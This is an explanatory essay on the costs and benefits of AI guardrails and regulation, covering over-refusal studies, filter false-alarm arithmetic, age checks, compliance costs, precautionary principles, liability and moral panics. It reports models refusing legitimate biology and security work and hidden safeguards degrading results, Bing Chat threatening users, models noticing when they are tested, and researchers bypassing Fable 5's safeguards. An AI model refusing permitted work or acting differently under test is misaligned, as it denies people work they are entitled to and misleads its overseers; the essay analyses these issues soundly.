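Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of requests on 12 harmless prompts. The gap between its refusal rates on risky and harmless prompts was 65% smaller than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the riskiest prompts, so on this test the extra refusals harmed biologists without making anyone safer. When a model runs one step of an automated experiment, a refusal stops the whole process. The test comes from Weidener and colleagues, who work for a company and had run into such refusals themselves. Even their riskiest prompts described legitimate research, so refusing them was not always right either.

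Security researchers have a similar problem because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague answers to 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attack. Students who said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed the claim from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have treated the claim as a trick, since attackers also pretend to be authorised.

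Those models are old, but developers still face the trade-off. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose that developers judge each request by its technical content, weighing how much an answer would help attackers against how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. That would be fairer than banning a topic, though some requests are equally useful to attackers and defenders.

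The critics' best example comes from June 2026, after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Yet Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the bypass added almost no risk, while the classifier disrupted programmers' work. Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets past the filter reaches only harmless material. This is a sensible guard against unknown bypasses, but it means the company expects to inconvenience legitimate users.

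A comparison in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a rough idea of how much useful work guardrails prevent. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has lighter safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. The full safeguards seem to have prevented the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

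Anthropic also expects Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to cause about 60% fewer interruptions than the previous version's. Part of the expected drop comes from a policy change that lets users search for software flaws. Commercial pressure may also have contributed. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

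Giving vetted professionals lighter safeguards disrupts their work less, but it favours people at recognised organisations. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic also warns approved security workers that its filters may still block permitted work.

Less is known about how often chatbots refuse people in distress, because researchers tested chatbots' answers about suicide by asking single questions, not by studying conversations with people who needed help.

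Hidden safeguards are harder to justify than visible ones. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards that restricted some work on developing AI models. A person who doesn't know about a restriction can't complain about it, rephrase the request or switch to another product, and may trust a result that the safeguard has made worse. Anthropic later made these safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Telling users about a block has little downside and lets outsiders count the safeguard's mistakes.

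### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless conversations if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones.

Suppose a filter screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. It flags 900 of the dangerous ones and 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Only about 8% of its flags are correct, and it interrupts about 11 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it catches.

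If the filter caught 99% of the dangerous conversations instead of 90%, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to 9%. Flagging fewer harmless conversations raises that share much more, as the table shows for a filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones.

| Harmless conversations flagged | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous | Correct flags if 1 in 100,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
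| 1% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 8% |

Serious attempts to make a biological weapon are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100,000. Nearly everyone a biology filter stops will therefore be harmless, even if the filter is excellent. A developer may still accept this if a single missed attempt could kill thousands of people.

A second, more careful check can reduce mistaken flags. Suppose it confirms 90% of the correct flags from the first example but only 5% of the mistaken ones. That leaves 810 correct flags and about 500 mistaken ones, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct, but the system now catches 81% of the dangerous conversations instead of 90%. The second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging a novelist's suicide scene.

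The company's response to a flag matters as much as how often flags are wrong. If a mistaken helpline message annoys a user as much as losing 10 cents would, the mistakes do about $1.11 of harm for each dangerous conversation caught. If the company sends the police instead, and each mistaken visit does $1,000 of harm, the total is about $11,100 for each one caught. A filter accurate enough for offering a helpline number can therefore be far too inaccurate for sending officers to someone's home.

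These numbers also help check the invented crisis feature, which cost $70 million a year on a service with 100 million users. If each user has 100 conversations a year, a filter that flags 1% of harmless ones will interrupt about 100 million of them. At 10 cents each, these interruptions cost $10 million, which fits easily within the $70 million. At $1 each, they cost $100 million, which raises the total to $160 million and the break-even share from 0.35% to 0.8%. That is still far below the 10% the age check needed, so the feature remains fairly easy to justify even if false alarms are ten times as annoying as its designers assumed.

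### Age checks and monitoring

A company that verifies ages has to check every user to find out which ones are children. If a service has 90 million adult users, an age check that wrongly rejects 1% of them will shut out 900,000 adults until they can prove their age another way. The other adults will have handed over an identity document or a scan of their face, which criminals could steal.

Ambrose argues that legislators are reusing a social-media policy that cuts children off from a technology's benefits without targeting its risks. Ambrose prefers a child flag on phones and computers, which would not require chatbot companies to collect more personal information. An opinion column in The Blaze adds the civil-liberties argument that people need to be able to seek information and ask sensitive questions without the law exposing who they are. This is a strong point about chatbots, because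 people ask them about illnesses, debts and violent partners. Someone planning to leave an abusive spouse has good reason not to link that conversation to a passport.

A crisis detector has to process private conversations, and it becomes much more intrusive if it alerts someone else. An alert to a teenager's parents could reveal that the teenager is gay or has been talking about violence at home. At the accuracy in the first example, 11 out of 12 such alerts would be mistakes. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have nobody else to talk to.

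AI companies can monitor without storing all the data themselves. Under a system Anthropic is introducing, business customers store the data on infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review. An individual user can't run such a system, but a detector could show a helpline number without storing the conversation or telling anyone.

A ban on chatbots for minors would protect their privacy better than monitoring but would take away the most support. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a survey in which 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI, 24% of them daily. Most of that use may be unrelated to mental health, but a ban would end homework help as well as late-night conversations. Ambrose favours parental controls instead and praises a bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off notifications.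 These controls, like the child flag, depend on attentive parents.

Supporters of a legal duty of care reply the current system relies too much on companies' goodwill. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that companies can quietly drop voluntary protections, and that AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies also profit when users stay longer. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

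This reply works better against the argument for self-regulation than against the argument about privacy. A duty to take reasonable precautions does not in itself require identity documents or a ban. But a company that faces large claims for harming minors may decide that the safest precaution is to exclude them, and then check everyone's age. Legislators could reduce that pressure by stating that the duty doesn't require age verification and by judging companies on the results of their safety tests.

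Americans for Responsible Innovation also warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. That is a reason to apply the duty to every company and to avoid banning teenagers from the services that protect them best.

### Compliance

California's rules on automated decisions show how much an official cost estimate can change. The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed them in 2024 together with rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. In its Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, the agency estimated the direct cost of the whole package at about $3.5 billion in the first year, an average of roughly $67,000 for each of the approximately 52,000 businesses it expected the rules to cover.

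The agency's staff estimated that the rules on automated decisions alone would cost $834 million in the first year. In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules to cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The estimate fell to $143 million, and staff expected that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

The estimated cost fell 83% mainly because the rules covered fewer decisions. For example, a job applicant may lose protection if a manager reviews a program's recommendation and makes the final choice. A comparison of costs and benefits should therefore count the lost protection as well as the savings. Both cost figures are forecasts, because the agency gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules.

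Compliance usually burdens small firms more relative to their size, because much of the work is the same whatever a company earns. A cost of $67,000 is about 0.7% of annual revenue for a business that takes in $10 million, and less than 0.001% for one that takes in $10 billion. California's privacy law exempts many small businesses, but it covers those that handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and a small app can reach that number quickly.

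Differing state laws raise these costs. Ambrose warns that state chatbot bills could become a patchwork, and a start-up would need legal advice on each one. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that broad regulation can keep new companies out of the market. If so, users also face higher prices and fewer choices, which estimates of firms' direct costs leave out.

Exempting small firms is a problem because even a tiny one can run a harmful companion app. Lawmakers could instead base a firm's duties on what its product does. A three-person company that makes a spelling checker would have almost no duties, while one that makes a virtual girlfriend for teenagers would have to test it.

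### When caution may injure people

Delaying a product does harm if the product is safer than what people use in the meantime. Waymo's driverless cars are the best example. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). If that is right, Waymo's cars would prevent 82 of every 100 injury crashes that people would have on the same roads, and a regulator who kept the cars off those roads would allow those crashes to happen.

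On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

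The 82% figure is weak evidence against this restriction. Waymo produced it and has a commercial interest in the result. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles must come from city streets. Freeways normally have no pedestrians or junctions, but a mistake at high speed is more likely to kill someone. A car that avoids cyclists very well may still be dangerous to workers in a freeway construction zone.

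The restriction could still be a mistake. Some passengers will have driven themselves on the freeway instead, and others will have taken slower routes through city traffic. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than people on freeways, the ban will cause injuries in crashes that Waymo would have avoided. The people injured will be harder to identify than the workers whom a car nearly hit, because nobody can trace a particular injury to the ban.

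California could reduce both risks by requiring Waymo to report its freeway miles and crashes separately, and by lifting the restriction once the company shows that its cars recognise closures. Leaving the city service running was sensible because the evidence of safety there is much stronger, and a statewide ban on all of Waymo's rides would have been far harder to defend. But the company's safety record doesn't excuse every fault. By 30 November it had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one had no fix yet.

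### State power over speech

People use chatbots to find information and to write, so a law about a chatbot's answers can also restrict what its users read and say. The Cato Institute's 2024 paper argues that users can leave a company whose product is biased more easily than they can escape a government mandate. Cato's *Colorado's AI Law Hands Government Control Over Speech* (2026) applies this argument to a Colorado law that xAI has challenged in court. It warns that a state that can punish speech it dislikes gains control over the information people receive about controversial subjects.

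Vague wording makes the danger worse. The column in The Blaze criticises a bill that would outlaw chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain kinds of constitutionally protected speech. If a company can be punished for a bad answer but never for a refusal, it will make its chatbot refuse whenever it is unsure. A law against encouraging self-harm could then stop a chatbot from discussing a novel about suicide, even if no official asked for that.

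Requiring government approval before release would give officials even more influence, because a company earns nothing from a model until they approve it. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration could begin by asking for proof that a model won't help with cyberattacks and later make demands about what the model says. Londono (2026) observes in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

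Part of this has already happened, which makes it harder to dismiss as speculation than an AI catastrophe. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) criticises the government for singling out one company's models.

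The episode shows that government officials can take a widely used tool away from everyone within days, over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, revealed no capability that weaker models lacked. Users who relied on Fable 5 for work lost it for almost three weeks. The order isn't evidence of censorship, because the government had a security reason for it and did not object to any political opinion.

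These objections apply much more strongly to some guardrails than to others. A company that chooses to filter sexual deepfakes gives the state no new power, a duty to report break-ins by AI agents gives it very little, and a licence that officials can refuse for unstated reasons gives it a great deal. Legislators who want to restrict models can limit the danger by defining the prohibited harm narrowly, publishing the criteria for any order, giving each order an expiry date, and letting companies and users challenge it quickly in court.

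## Acting before the evidence is complete

Legislators usually have to decide on a guardrail before anyone knows how much harm the AI system causes or how much of that harm the guardrail would prevent. Acting early and waiting can both do harm, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

Evidence arrives slowly because models change faster than researchers can study their effects on society, and because developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Tests before release don't reliably predict how risky a model will be in practice. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

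Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma but don't resolve it, because they make no policy recommendations. A government can sometimes act and learn at the same time, which makes the dilemma less stark. Waiting helps only if someone is collecting the evidence in the meantime.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known answer to the dilemma is the precautionary principle from environmental policy, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". Its supporters cite cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger to people's lungs because no one had proved a causal link. By the time scientists did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

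The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two influential wordings of the principle. The weak form comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

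The weak form of the precautionary principle rules out the argument that a government should do nothing about chatbots and suicide until someone has proved a link, but it doesn't help legislators choose between a helpline message and a ban. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein says that no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Suppose a company had to prove that its chatbot causes less than 1% of the suicides among its users. At an illustrative rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, it would have to follow about 800 million users and 800 million similar non-users for a year to distinguish an effect that small from chance. No company could do this, so it would have to withdraw the chatbot. But a ban might also lead to deaths, because some people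 turn to chatbots in a crisis, and the ban's supporters couldn't prove that the ban was safe either. The strong form seems to give an answer only if people ignore some of the risks.

Defenders can reply that the Wingspread statement also calls for examining every alternative, including doing nothing. That is sensible, but once people compare the risks of all the alternatives, the burden of proof no longer settles the question.

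### Versions that can guide a decision

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel tries to answer the objection that the principle is either vacuous or irrational. Several philosophers and officials have tried to find a version that is neither.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own the rule is far too cautious. It favours an option worth either 7 or 6 over one worth either 15 or 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the likelihoods with any confidence, people care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

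Few near-term harms meet these conditions. The evidence on suicide supports at least a rough range for the share attributable to chatbots, and hundreds of millions of people care a great deal about what they gain from using them. Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle fits catastrophic risk better, and Druzin and colleagues also apply the principle to that kind of risk. Gardiner's version does support isolating AI agents during tests, since developers lose almost nothing by disconnecting them from the internet, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports this too.

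A less pessimistic rule is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the result of the best option in hindsight. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) explains how a doctor could use the rule to choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. If the doctor knows only that the chance of illness lies within some range, the rule is to treat when the midpoint of that range is above the chance at which the two options are equally good.

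Legislators can use the same test because a guardrail's benefit rises in proportion to the attributable share. If the share for suicide lies between zero and 5%, the midpoint is 2.5%. The invented crisis feature passes because it breaks even at 0.35%, while the age check and the ban fail because they break even at 10% and 20%. The test works without probabilities, but its result depends entirely on the ends of the range. No evidence strictly rules out a share of 20%, and extending the range that far would raise the midpoint to 10%, just enough for the age check to break even.

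Steel requires a precaution to be consistent with the standard that justifies it. Suppose legislators decide to restrict anything that credible evidence suggests could cause deaths. Lawsuits and case reports might meet that standard for chatbots. But if equally good evidence suggests that a ban would cause deaths, the same standard counts against the ban. A helpline message passes easily because nobody has a credible account of how it would kill people. A guardrail that abruptly ends conversations about suicide is more doubtful, because people on crisis lines can react badly to being disconnected. The consistency requirement applies to harms of any size, although legislators still have to compare drawbacks to choose among the measures that pass.

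The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives more practical guidance. It says officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure should be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, consistent with measures in similar areas, based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and subject to review as the science develops. The Commission warns that a total ban may be disproportionate, but accepts that it is sometimes the only possible response. It also declines to make a general rule that producers bear the burden of proof.

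These conditions suit near-term harms because none of them requires a catastrophe. Consistency is especially useful. If a search engine may answer questions about suicide as long as it displays a helpline number, legislators who want to ban a chatbot for answering the same questions should explain why the chatbot is more dangerous. Proportionality limits restrictions less than it seems to, because politicians choose the level of protection. A government that decided to tolerate no chatbot-related deaths could call almost any restriction proportional, unless it took seriously the duty to examine costs.

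### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They warned that significant legislation could otherwise do more harm than good. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later and also cited the need for empirical evidence.

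*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that such a standard leads policymakers to neglect harms that are hard to measure. For example, researchers can easily detect when a model makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group. But after developers train it to stop, it may still associate the group with unflattering ideas in ways that are much harder to detect.

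Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the decisions that led to this. A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth.

Casper and colleagues also see a parallel with the tobacco industry, which called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 paper, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the paper did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the paper's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

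The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it seems. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to disregard evidence that would have met a high standard. Nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots and suicide. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out another difference, which is that some leading figures in AI publicise the risks of their own technology, although they may do so to persuade regulators to rely on them.

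A better lesson from tobacco is that companies can suppress the evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the suppression of independent research on tobacco limited consumers' choices and led to expensive, unnecessary litigation. This supports rules that produce information, and the two sides mostly agree on such rules.

| Measure | Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 | Casper and colleagues |
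|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | Would help people analyse risks, but the details need study | Adopt now |
| A register of advanced models | Might improve transparency | Adopt now |
| Reports of harm after release | Part of an early-warning system | Adopt now |
| Restrictions on models or their uses | Need strong evidence if highly committal | Need careful cost-benefit analysis |

Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, such as restrictions. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process measures, such as transparency, registration and reporting, sooner, because the less people know, the more they need the information these measures provide.

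The remaining disagreement is largely about urgency. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wanted more research on which models a transparency law should cover, because no solid evidence supported the existing thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues reply that a rough threshold is good enough when the worst result is unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

Even this gap had narrowed by 2025. Several signatories of the 2024 paper also worked on the California report, which recommends public transparency, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and reporting of harm. The report also counts modelling and historical comparison as evidence. For example, it notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

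Some measures are hard to classify. A required audit produces information, but if a company can't release its model until the auditor has finished, the audit also restricts release. Legislators should then count the delay as a drawback.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process rules. Governments could set up institutes to study risks and evaluate AI systems, and could require developers to register their most advanced models, including those they use only internally. Developers would have to assess the risks themselves, let an independent organisation do the same, monitor a model's effects after release and report serious incidents promptly. Other goals include labels on AI-generated content, records of how to shut a system down, and protection for employees who report violations.

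Monitoring reports could fill some of the gaps in the evidence on chatbots. OpenAI voluntarily published an estimate of how many users talk about suicide, but doing so doesn't oblige it to update the figure. Regular reports from every large company, using the same definitions, would show whether the problem was growing and which products handled it best.

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted only one, an AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments.

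One objection is that the goals would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that large companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most demanding practices. This is a good answer for those companies, and many of the goals apply only to developers of the most advanced systems. But those goals don't cover small companies that run companion apps on cheaper models, and some of the near-term harm comes from those apps.

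Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from facts about the products it uses. They are right as long as the information is accurate. But one ambiguous checkbox made Amazon's CyberTipline reports look like evidence of AI-generated abuse. Reporting rules therefore need precise definitions, or they may mislead the people they are meant to inform.

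### What information is worth

Information is worth paying for if it could change a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is considering restricting companion apps, at a cost of $400 million a year. If the apps do serious harm, the restriction would prevent $1 billion of it a year, for a net gain of $600 million. If they don't, the $400 million is wasted. Officials think there is a 30% chance that the harm is real. On average, the restriction would lose $100 million a year (0.3 × $600 million − 0.7 × $400 million), so the government shouldn't adopt it yet.

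Now suppose a reporting rule would cost $20 million and reveal within a year whether the harm is real. The government would then adopt the restriction only if it was worthwhile, which would be worth $180 million on average (0.3 × $600 million) in the following year alone. That is nine times the cost of the reporting rule, even though the rule prevents no harm by itself.

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose the reports are right only 80% of the time, whether or not the harm is real. They then have a 24% chance of leading to a justified restriction and a 14% chance of leading to a mistaken one. The average gain falls to $88 million (0.24 × $600 million − 0.14 × $400 million), which is still more than four times the cost.

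If officials had initially thought the harm was only 1% likely, the same reports would be worthless. Even an alarming result would raise the probability to only about 4%, too low to justify the restriction, so the government would not impose it whatever the reports showed. A process measure therefore makes sense only if the harm is plausible, though it need not be proven.

Substantive measures can produce information too. A company that gives a crisis feature to a random half of its users learns how much harm the feature prevents, and it can switch the feature off if it doesn't work. The trial could be worth running even if the company thinks the feature will probably fail.

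### A sliding standard of proof

The same example can be used to calculate how likely a harm must be to justify a restriction. This calculation assumes that conclusive evidence will arrive in a year whatever the government does, and that the government can then repeal a mistaken restriction. Compared with waiting, acting now gains $600 million if the harm is real and wastes $400 million if it isn't. The government should therefore act now if the chance that the harm is real is above 40%, which is the possible waste divided by the sum of the possible waste and the possible gain. The break-even point for Dominitz and Manski's doctor has the same form.

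If legislators couldn't repeal the restriction for five years, a mistake would waste $2 billion. The gain from acting now would still be only $600 million, because a government that waited could adopt the restriction a year later. The required chance rises to 77%.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Required chance of real harm if repeal is possible after one year | Required chance if repeal takes five years |
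|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5% | 21% |
| $400 million | 40% | 77% |
| $800 million | 80% | 95% |

The exact percentages depend on the invented figures, but the required probability of harm is always higher for measures that are more burdensome or take longer to undo. A plausible harm is enough to justify a helpline message or an incident-reporting rule. An age check needs more evidence because it burdens users more, and because nobody can undo the theft of their identity documents. A ban on a widely used chatbot needs strong evidence. The legal proportionality test also requires more justification for heavier measures, but the sliding standard concerns how sure officials have to be about the harm.

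Waiting for more evidence before adopting a safeguard is sometimes harder to undo than adopting it. A developer can still publish a model's weights after a month of testing, but it can't recall them once they are published. A short delay therefore takes less evidence to justify for an open release than for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw.

### Temporary rules that stay

Temporary rules often outlast their purpose. Officials get used to their powers, established companies may like a rule that keeps out new competitors, and a busy legislature has to find time for repeal. The European Commission's guidance doesn't solve this problem, because it ties provisional measures to scientific progress instead of a time limit. A measure can stay for as long as the evidence is incomplete and the risk seems too high, which could be indefinitely if nobody does the research.

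Legislators can include this danger in the calculation. Suppose there is an even chance that a restriction meant to last one year will last five. At $400 million a year, a mistaken restriction would then waste an average of $1.2 billion, and the chance of real harm needed to justify it would rise from 40% to 67%. For a measure that costs $50 million a year, it would rise only from 5% to 14%. The objection is therefore much stronger against expensive restrictions than against cheap ones.

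An expiry date helps because supporters of a restriction have to make the case for it again, but a useful guardrail may lapse while a legislature is deadlocked. Expiry dates make the most sense for burdensome restrictions. A reporting rule that is easy to follow doesn't need one.

Legislators should also decide who will produce the missing evidence, as the European Commission recommends. A company that wants to escape a restriction has a motive to study whether its product is safe, which it might otherwise prefer not to know. Someone independent would have to check the results.

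Companies can revise their guardrails faster than legislatures can revise laws. Anthropic, for example, retrained Fable 5's biology filter about two months after the model's release. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to argue that early design choices can persist for decades, which is a reason to build in safety from the start. But an early mistake in a law can also persist, so a voluntary guardrail may be the better first step where a company is willing to act.

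### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

A government can let victims sue after they are harmed instead of writing rules in advance. Courts then have evidence about an actual case. Companies usually know more about their products than legislators do, and under liability they can choose their own precautions. A company whose product hurts nobody pays no damages. These are considerable advantages when legislators know little about a risk.

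But liability works badly when a product causes a small share of a common harm. Suppose a chatbot causes 500 of the 10,000 suicides among its users. Without further evidence, each family can show only a 5% chance that the chatbot caused the death, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. A court that relied on statistics alone would reject all 10,000 claims, and the company would pay nothing for the 500 deaths. A chat log can provide stronger evidence, but only in some cases.

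Liability is less suited to misuse such as sexual deepfakes than to break-ins by AI agents. The person who made a deepfake may be anonymous or have no money, and a victim who sues the developer instead may have to show that a reasonable filter would have stopped the image. Even if the victim wins, an award can't undo the humiliation. After a break-in, logs record what the agent did, the victims are often companies with lawyers, and the largest developers can afford to pay.

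Liability can also make companies too cautious. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick's warning that strict liability for harmful speech, under which people pay for harm even if they were careful, would deter valuable speech too. It would give chatbot companies the same reason to refuse too much as a vague speech law would. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a company that took reasonable care doesn't have to pay.

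Advance rules and liability work better together. A company with no duty to document risks has a reason not to write them down, because opponents can use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a design problem may later implicate the company. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case where a company's internal communications about risk counted against it.

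If every large developer has to document its risks, none can keep quiet about them. One of the 15 goals would also let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. A company that skipped a test its rivals had run would then have to explain why. Companies might respond with bland assessments edited by their lawyers, which is a good reason to require independent assessments too.

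Insurance could encourage precautions before anyone is hurt, because insurers can charge careless companies more. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments encourage insurance for this reason. To set prices, however, insurers need to know how often each kind of system causes losses, and mandatory incident reports would be one of the few sources of that data.

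## How to tell proportionate precaution from alarmism

Legislators who apply a sliding standard of proof still have to judge how likely a harm is, and fear or indifference can distort that judgement. Alarmism is concern that exceeds what the evidence supports and does not fall when the evidence weakens. Complacency is concern that stays low even when the evidence of harm is strong. People in the AI debate often accuse each other of alarmism or complacency without saying what evidence would change their own minds.

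### Moral panics and the problem of proportion

Sociologists have studied exaggerated fears since the 1970s under the name "moral panic". Garland's *On the Concept of Moral Panic* summarises the five features that Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed in 1994. Reported conduct or a reported event causes concern. People treat those responsible as villains, or "folk devils". The reaction is broad and unified, it exaggerates the threat, and it appears suddenly and can fade just as fast.

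A panic differs from justified alarm only in being exaggerated, which sociologists call disproportionality. A real mass poisoning would also cause sudden, hostile and nearly unanimous concern. But calling a reaction disproportionate requires comparing the amount of concern with the amount of harm, and the two have no common unit. Slačálek concludes in *Morální panika a její kritici* that nobody can scientifically judge whether a reaction is proportionate. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* argues instead that researchers can examine exaggeration empirically.

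Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defends the concept of disproportionality with the example of LSD. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today", worse than the Vietnam War. The next year *Science* published a study that linked it to chromosome damage. The claim spread nationwide, while a careful refutation in 1971 got much less attention. Goode compares LSD with alcohol, which also causes delusions and damages fetuses but caused far less outrage at the time. He also points out that two critics contradict themselves by arguing both that disproportion cannot be measured and that the reaction to LSD was proportionate.

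Comparing one danger with another is useful but gives only a relative answer. It can't show whether people worried too much about LSD or too little about alcohol. Goode also lists clues to a panic, such as false horror stories, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words like "epidemic" and "plague". Anyone can check whether a story is true or an outcome is rare. Heated language is a much weaker clue, since people also use it about real disasters.

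### Why people misjudge new dangers

When a possible outcome arouses strong emotions, people tend to ignore how unlikely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) names this tendency and cites experiments on electric shocks and arsenic. In one experiment, people said how much they would have to be paid to risk a painful but harmless shock, and the amount was almost the same for a 1% chance as for certainty. Someone who reads a teenager's last messages to a chatbot could similarly picture the death without asking how many teenagers use chatbots.

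Judging risks by the examples that come to mind can also produce complacency. Sunstein points out in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases that went wrong. A harm that leaves no shocking transcript or photograph, such as an unfair score on a benefit application, may therefore attract too little concern.

Fears about new technology tend to repeat. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with a paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 a psychiatrist blamed comic books for delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictive laws, but teenage aggression remained a problem.

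Orben describes a four-stage cycle. People become worried about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have little theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts. Evidence didn't calm people down in any of her examples; they moved on to worrying about something else.

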